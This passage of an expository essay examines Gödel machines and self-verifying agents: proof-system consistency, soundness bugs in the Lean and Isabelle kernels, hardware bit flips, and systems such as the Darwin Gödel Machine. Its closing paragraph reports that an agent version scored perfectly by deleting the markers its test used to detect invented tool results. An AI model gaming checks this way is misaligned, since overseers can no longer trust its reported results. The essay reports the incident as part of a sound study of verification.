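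Demski and colleagues consider this assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The Löbian obstacle came from assuming that a successor's theorems are true. The new assumption replaces that one and requires only that the agent's estimates of its own choices are good enough. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, and handling these properly would require something like the 2013 reflection principle.

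The assumption about fixed actions excludes many of the rewrites that would increase a Gödel machine's utility. If each instruction carries a penalty, for example, a faster subroutine can increase utility without changing any output. Demski and colleagues exclude environments that reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. Their theorem therefore explains why an agent might keep its values and its way of choosing, but not how it could approve a more efficient version of itself.

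Demski and colleagues want to extend the result to agents with limited computing power by using logical induction. However, an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The agent also needs probabilities for sentences that describe its complete future beliefs, and these sentences are too long for the inductor to have assigned them probabilities. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to assign these probabilities so that each day's new beliefs count as an observation. But his conditions allow the inductor to be certain that tomorrow's beliefs will be the same as today's, which gives any change probability 0. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that further conditions would lead to a theorem.

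### Which probability does the decision need?

In the formula 49p − 40, p is the probability that one particular target theorem is true. This can be lower than the probability that A is consistent, because A can be consistent and still prove a false target theorem, as in the endless search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. It can also be higher, because an inconsistent A can prove true target theorems. For example, if the contradiction involves an axiom about enormous sets and the proof only adds up finitely many rewards, the proof may still be sound.

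Let c be the probability that A is consistent. Given that the machine has found its proof, let t be the probability that the theorem is true if A is consistent, and f the probability that it is true if A is inconsistent. Then

p = c × t + (1 − c) × f

The numbers in this table are invented:

| c | t | f | p | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.65 | Accept |
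| 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | Refuse |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.797 | −0.95 | Refuse |

In the first two rows, the theorem is a universal claim, so it is true if A is consistent. The machine accepts the rewrite in the first row although it is only 70% sure that A is consistent, because the theorem could well be true even if A is inconsistent. In the second row, the theorem would be false if A were inconsistent. This could happen if the searcher finds short faulty proofs before good ones. In the third row, A is almost certainly consistent, but the theorem is of a kind that a consistent system can prove even when it is false.

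The agent can estimate p better if it knows which axioms the proof uses. If a proof uses only arithmetic and the definition of the utilities, its conclusion is true as long as those axioms are true, whatever doubts the agent has about the rest of A. A logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic could also use A's record of correct proofs. If A has proved many target theorems that finite calculations later confirmed, the inductor can learn to expect the next theorem of that kind to be true. It has no such record for claims that no calculation can settle, and a false axiom about a program that never halts leads A to prove false claims of this kind.

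## How safe is the assumption for proof systems in use?

The last table used made-up values for c, the probability that A is consistent. For a real machine, this probability depends on more than the axioms. Logicians have published inconsistent axioms, and programmers have released proof checkers that accept invalid proofs. A memory fault could also make a Gödel machine derive a contradiction, even if its axioms and checker were perfect.

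### Grounds for trusting arithmetic and set theory

Most mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent because its axioms seem true of the whole numbers. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that it is consistent. He assigned each derivation an ordinal, a possibly infinite number that measures its complexity, and described a procedure that turns any derivation of 0 = 1 into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating the procedure would produce ordinals that shrink forever, which is impossible, so there is no derivation of 0 = 1.

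The simplest infinite ordinals behave like a counter with two numbers. Each move either lowers the second number, or lowers the first and resets the second to any value. Starting from (2, 3), the counter might move to (2, 0), jump to (1, 1,000,000), count down for a million moves and then jump to (0, 10^100). It must still stop eventually, because the first number can fall only twice. Gentzen's ordinals, which lie below one called ε₀, correspond to much more elaborate counters.

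Apart from the claim that these counters always stop, the proof needs only primitive recursive arithmetic. Peano arithmetic proves the claim for each particular ordinal below ε₀ but not for all of them at once, since it would then prove its own consistency. Someone who doubts Peano arithmetic may doubt the claim too. But the proof reduces what one has to believe, from induction for every property arithmetic can express to a longer induction for properties a program can check.

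Experts have also looked for contradictions. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk found an error in the proof, and Nelson withdrew the claim within days.

ZFC has no consistency proof like Gentzen's. The main argument for its consistency is that its axioms seem true of sets formed in stages, where each stage contains every set whose members appeared at earlier stages. This assumes that the stages go on far enough, which the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal would guarantee. Mathematicians have also used most of the axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

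### The logics of Isabelle and Lean

Higher-order logic, on which Isabelle/HOL is based, requires much weaker assumptions than ZFC. Its types can be read as non-empty sets and its functions as sets of pairs. Fallenstein and Kumar use a machine-checked proof, written in HOL4, that every sentence provable in this logic is true under this reading. The proof assumes a few axioms about sets, such as that an infinite set exists and that the subsets of any set form a set. They derive these axioms from the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, but note that the logic doesn't require such a strong assumption.

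That proof doesn't cover everything in Isabelle, which also lets users give one symbol different definitions for different types. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that this could lead to a contradiction. In their example, the elements of a type T are exactly "true" and c, where c is a truth value defined as "T has two different elements".

- If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false.
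- If c is false, T has two elements, "true" and "false", so c is true.

Isabelle checked definitions for circularity but missed circles that passed through the definition of a type, so it could accept definitions that made the logic inconsistent. Kunčar and Popescu proposed a stricter check and proved that definitions which pass it keep the logic consistent. Isabelle's developers adopted a check of this kind.

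Lean's logic assumes more. Its types belong to larger types called universes, which form an infinite hierarchy. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites Carneiro's earlier proof that Lean 3 is consistent relative to ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for every whole number n. The proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, because Lean 4 has new kinds of type definition and a new rule for structures. Carneiro is formalising the new theory but has not yet settled which rules a valid type definition may add.

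### Foundations that failed

In 1893, Gottlob Frege published the first volume of a system meant to derive arithmetic from logic. One of its axioms implied that every property determines a collection of the things that have it. In 1902, when the second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. The axiom implies that this collection exists, but it would be a member of itself exactly when it is not, which is a contradiction. Frege added a repair in an appendix, but later logicians showed that the repaired axiom contradicts the existence of more than one object.

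ZFC avoids Russell's contradiction because a property can only define a subset of an existing set B. The members of B that are not members of themselves form a set R. If R were in B, the contradiction would return, so the argument shows only that R is not in B.

In 1932 Alonzo Church published a foundation for logic in which any function could apply to anything, including itself. He revised it the next year to remove a contradiction, but in 1935 his students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that the system was still inconsistent. Haskell Curry later found a much shorter argument. Self-application makes it possible to write a sentence X that means "if X, then P", where P can be any sentence:

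1. Suppose X is true. Then "if X, then P" is true, so P is true.
2. Line 1 shows that if X, then P.
3. Line 2 is what X states, so X is true.
4. P is true, from lines 2 and 3.

The usual proof of Löb's theorem has almost the same structure, but it uses a sentence that means "if A proves this sentence, then P". A consistent A avoids the paradox because it can't in general infer P from "A proves P".

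In 1971, Per Martin-Löf proposed a type theory with a type of all types, which contained itself. His argument for the theory's consistency also assumed such a type, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from the theory. Lean avoids Girard's contradiction with its ladder of universes, in which each universe belongs only to those above it. This ladder is also why Carneiro's consistency proof needs so many inaccessible cardinals.

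All these contradictions were discovered within ten years of publication, so the long record of Peano arithmetic and ZFC is evidence that they are consistent. But a Gödel machine's hardware, reward and environment axioms would be new, and the record of the arithmetic inside A is not evidence for their consistency. I think this is the best practical reason to state them as definitions inside an old system.

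### Small kernels and independent checkers

Even if the axioms are consistent, a bug can make a proof assistant accept a proof of 0 = 1. An agent acts on whatever its checker accepts, so such a bug does the same damage as a contradiction in A.

The standard defence is a small kernel. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, traces the idea to Edinburgh LCF, a 1970s system written in the programming language ML. Its kernel defines "theorem" as a protected data type. Other code can store theorems and use the kernel to combine them, but only the kernel's axioms and inference rules can create one. A mistake in the code that searches for proofs may then waste time or cause a failure, but it can't produce a false theorem. Schmidhuber's proof commands serve the same purpose in a Gödel machine.

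The kernel itself can still be wrong. In an Isabelle mailing list discussion with Schmalz, another contributor lists the main risks, including errors in the inference rules and in operations such as substitution, which has caused trouble in most or all systems for higher-order logic. The list also includes back doors, such as a command that loads theorems from disk without their proofs.

Lean can also export a complete proof for other programs to check. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn writes that the kernel is small enough for developers to write their own versions. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes one such version, nanoda, written in Rust. Carneiro wrote his checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself so that he can prove theorems about its code. It checks all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel.

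### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. Carneiro writes that the developers introduced bugs when they extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster. He found one while trying to verify the kernel, and it has since been fixed.

More bugs followed in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways to cheat already existed.

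The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after he reported it. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check some parameters in nested type definitions. The bug also affected comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

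In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models.

| Release | What was wrong | How the developers fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (July) | The kernel allowed unbound variables in certain definitions | It now checks for them |
| 4.32.2 (July) | The kernel skipped some parameters in nested type definitions | It now checks their types |
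| 4.34.0 (September) | The answer to "are these two expressions equal?" could depend on earlier questions | The kernel now stores each answer separately |
| 4.34.0 (September) | A test for whether a type is a proposition said "no" when it should have rejected the expression | The kernel now rejects it |
| 4.34.0 (September) | A counter for objects in memory could overflow and start again | The object is now frozen when its counter overflows |

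The overflow affected only checkers that run on Lean's own runtime software, and an attack needed at least 18 GB of free memory. The overflow was not an error in the logic. The same release also requires a newer version of an outside library for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean's results unsound. Users therefore have to trust software beyond the kernel.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

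### Can a second checker catch them?

Nanoda rejected both attacks based on the stored answers about equality. But it accepted the false proof based on the test for propositions, because it had the same bug. It also accepted the disproof of the Collatz conjecture, although it didn't have the bug that made Lean accept it. As Lean Language Reference explains, a single proof can exploit one bug in the official kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, and Kumar's proof did this. A third party had already found the bug in nanoda, and nanoda's developers had only just fixed it.

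Suppose two checkers each accept one in 1,000 faulty proofs, and their errors are independent. A faulty proof submitted by accident then has a one in a million chance of passing both, but someone who tries a billion different faulty proofs will find about 1,000 that pass.

According to the release notes for 4.34.0, the September bugs required deliberately constructed input and matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source. A mathematician is unlikely to write such a proof by accident. But a Gödel machine's searcher runs every short program in turn and accepts the first one that yields a target theorem, so it would find a short exploit before a long valid proof, even though it isn't looking for exploits. The suggester in a suggester-verifier agent is also an untrusted source, by design. The absence of accidental failures in mathematical practice is therefore weak evidence that the checker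 is safe for these agents.

### Memory that changes during a reading

Schmidhuber's warning about memory that changes while the machine is reading it concerns the command state2theorem. This command records what the machine finds in its memory as a theorem, so the machine doesn't have to derive from the axioms what it can look up.

Suppose a four-bit counter goes from 0111 (seven) to 1000 (eight) while the machine reads it from left to right. The machine reads the first 0 before the change and the last three zeros after it, and records 0000. The counter was never at zero, and the hardware axioms may prove this, in which case the recorded theorem would contradict them. Some memory is even harder to read because the reading procedure itself uses it, for example to track which bit comes next.

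The safeguard is the test that runs before each reading. If the test shows that the chosen bits might change, the command does nothing. In Schmidhuber's example of a successful reading, the machine issues the command at step 7,770,000, takes 5,555 steps to run the test and read the clock, and produces a theorem about step 7,775,555. He also suggests hardware that regularly copies fast-changing values, such as the instruction pointer, into a reserved area where the machine can read them. Even without such a copy, the machine can sometimes analyse the program to deduce a value it can't observe.

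This works if the hardware behaves as the axioms describe. The test checks whether the program might change a bit's value, not whether something else has changed it.

### One flipped bit

Suppose bit 200 belongs to a stored map that the program never alters. At step 5,000, a fault in the hardware changes the bit from 1 to 0. The machine reads it at step 6,000. The bit is stable during the reading, so it passes the test. The machine can then prove the following:

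1. Bit 200 is 1 at step 1, by an initial state axiom.
2. No instruction writes to bit 200 before step 6,000, from the program's code and the hardware axioms.
3. A bit keeps its value if no instruction writes to it, by a hardware axiom.
4. Bit 200 is 1 at step 6,000, from lines 1 to 3.
5. Bit 200 is 0 at step 6,000, by observation.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the machine can prove any target theorem. It clears its stored proof before trying each new proof technique, which removes line 5. But the bit stays wrong until something restores it, so until then the next technique can observe it and use the fault again.

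Rare faults add up over a long life. Suppose a machine has 10 billion bits, each with a chance of 1 in 10^15 of flipping in any given hour. One bit would flip about every 100,000 hours, or 11 years. The gasoline robot, which can run for 100 years, would have about nine flips.

A bit flip in the memory that stores the axioms needn't cause a contradiction. If an axiom gives a reward of 3, which is 11 in binary, flipping either bit turns it into 1 or 2. The machine would then have a consistent A and pursue the wrong goal.

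A designer can keep three copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next repair, the chance that the majority value is wrong is about 3 in a trillion. The designer can also follow Schmidhuber's proposal for error-prone hardware and weaken line 3 to say that a bit *probably* keeps its value. Line 5 would then be surprising but not contradictory.

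The suggester-verifier agent avoids the contradiction differently, by treating an observation o as an input to EU(o, a) instead of adding it as an axiom. A flipped bit may lead the agent to calculate the right action for the wrong observation, but it doesn't change the agent's formal system.

### Can the machine repair its own axioms?

An objection raised in 2004, soon after the first version of the design, is that the axioms may contain mistakes the machine could not fix. Schmidhuber lets the machine add derived theorems to its axioms, but this can't correct a false axiom, because a theorem has no better support than the axioms it is derived from.

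Dropping a false axiom is no easier. If A is consistent, the machine is in the same position as the gasoline robot with its wrong probability for the depots. If A is inconsistent, the machine can prove that dropping the faulty axiom is an improvement, but it can also prove the same about dropping all the others, so it would make the right repair only by luck.

So the objection is largely right, though a designer can weaken it by giving weights to several possible values instead of fixing one, or by adding a safety stop outside A. Schmidhuber's check command looks only for target theorems, but it could also look for a proof of 0 = 1 and halt the machine if it finds one. This stop needs no proof that A is consistent, but it helps only if the searcher finds the contradiction before a faulty target theorem. A separate program should therefore look for contradictions before the machine starts.

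### What builders have done

Bas Steunebrink and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported in 2011 that they had built a virtual machine to run a first Gödel machine written in self-referential code. A virtual machine is a program that imitates a computer, so its designers can specify exactly what each instruction does. This makes the hardware axioms easier to write, but the physical computer running it can still fail. I know of no Gödel machine that has since proved and carried out a useful rewrite of itself in a realistic environment.

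Fallenstein and Kumar planned to use their work in HOL4 to build a system that modifies and verifies itself. An anonymous reviewer noted that they had formalised a proof system but apparently had no program inside HOL to check its proofs, which a self-updating system would need. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed with the overview and reported that Kumar's follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed further development. He added that the aim was to encourage better verification tools, and that nobody intended to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers.

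A smaller system of this type now works. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each level can change how the level below it works, but only with a Lean proof that the change extends the existing behaviour without altering it. One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so (2 3 4) gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The rule for accepting changes can also change, but only with the approval of the level above.

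Amin suggests that language models could propose the changes and the proofs, so that only the kernel has to be trusted. This is a much more modest requirement than a proof about expected utility. But the kernel would then be checking proofs from a capable, untrusted program, which is the situation in which the bugs of 2026 matter.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and colleagues presented in 2025, does not use proofs. It starts with a coding agent made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, has it rewrite part of its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. The language model stays the same. Versions that still work go into the archive, even if they score below the best one. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems,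 and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

This design replaces the assumption of consistency with the assumption that test scores predict how well an agent will do what its designers want, including improving itself further. Chance alone limits the accuracy of this prediction. If an agent solves 100 of 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gain of two points may be due to chance. Adding tasks reduces this error but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. In one experiment, the designers tried to stop agents from inventing the results of tools they hadn't used, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented results.
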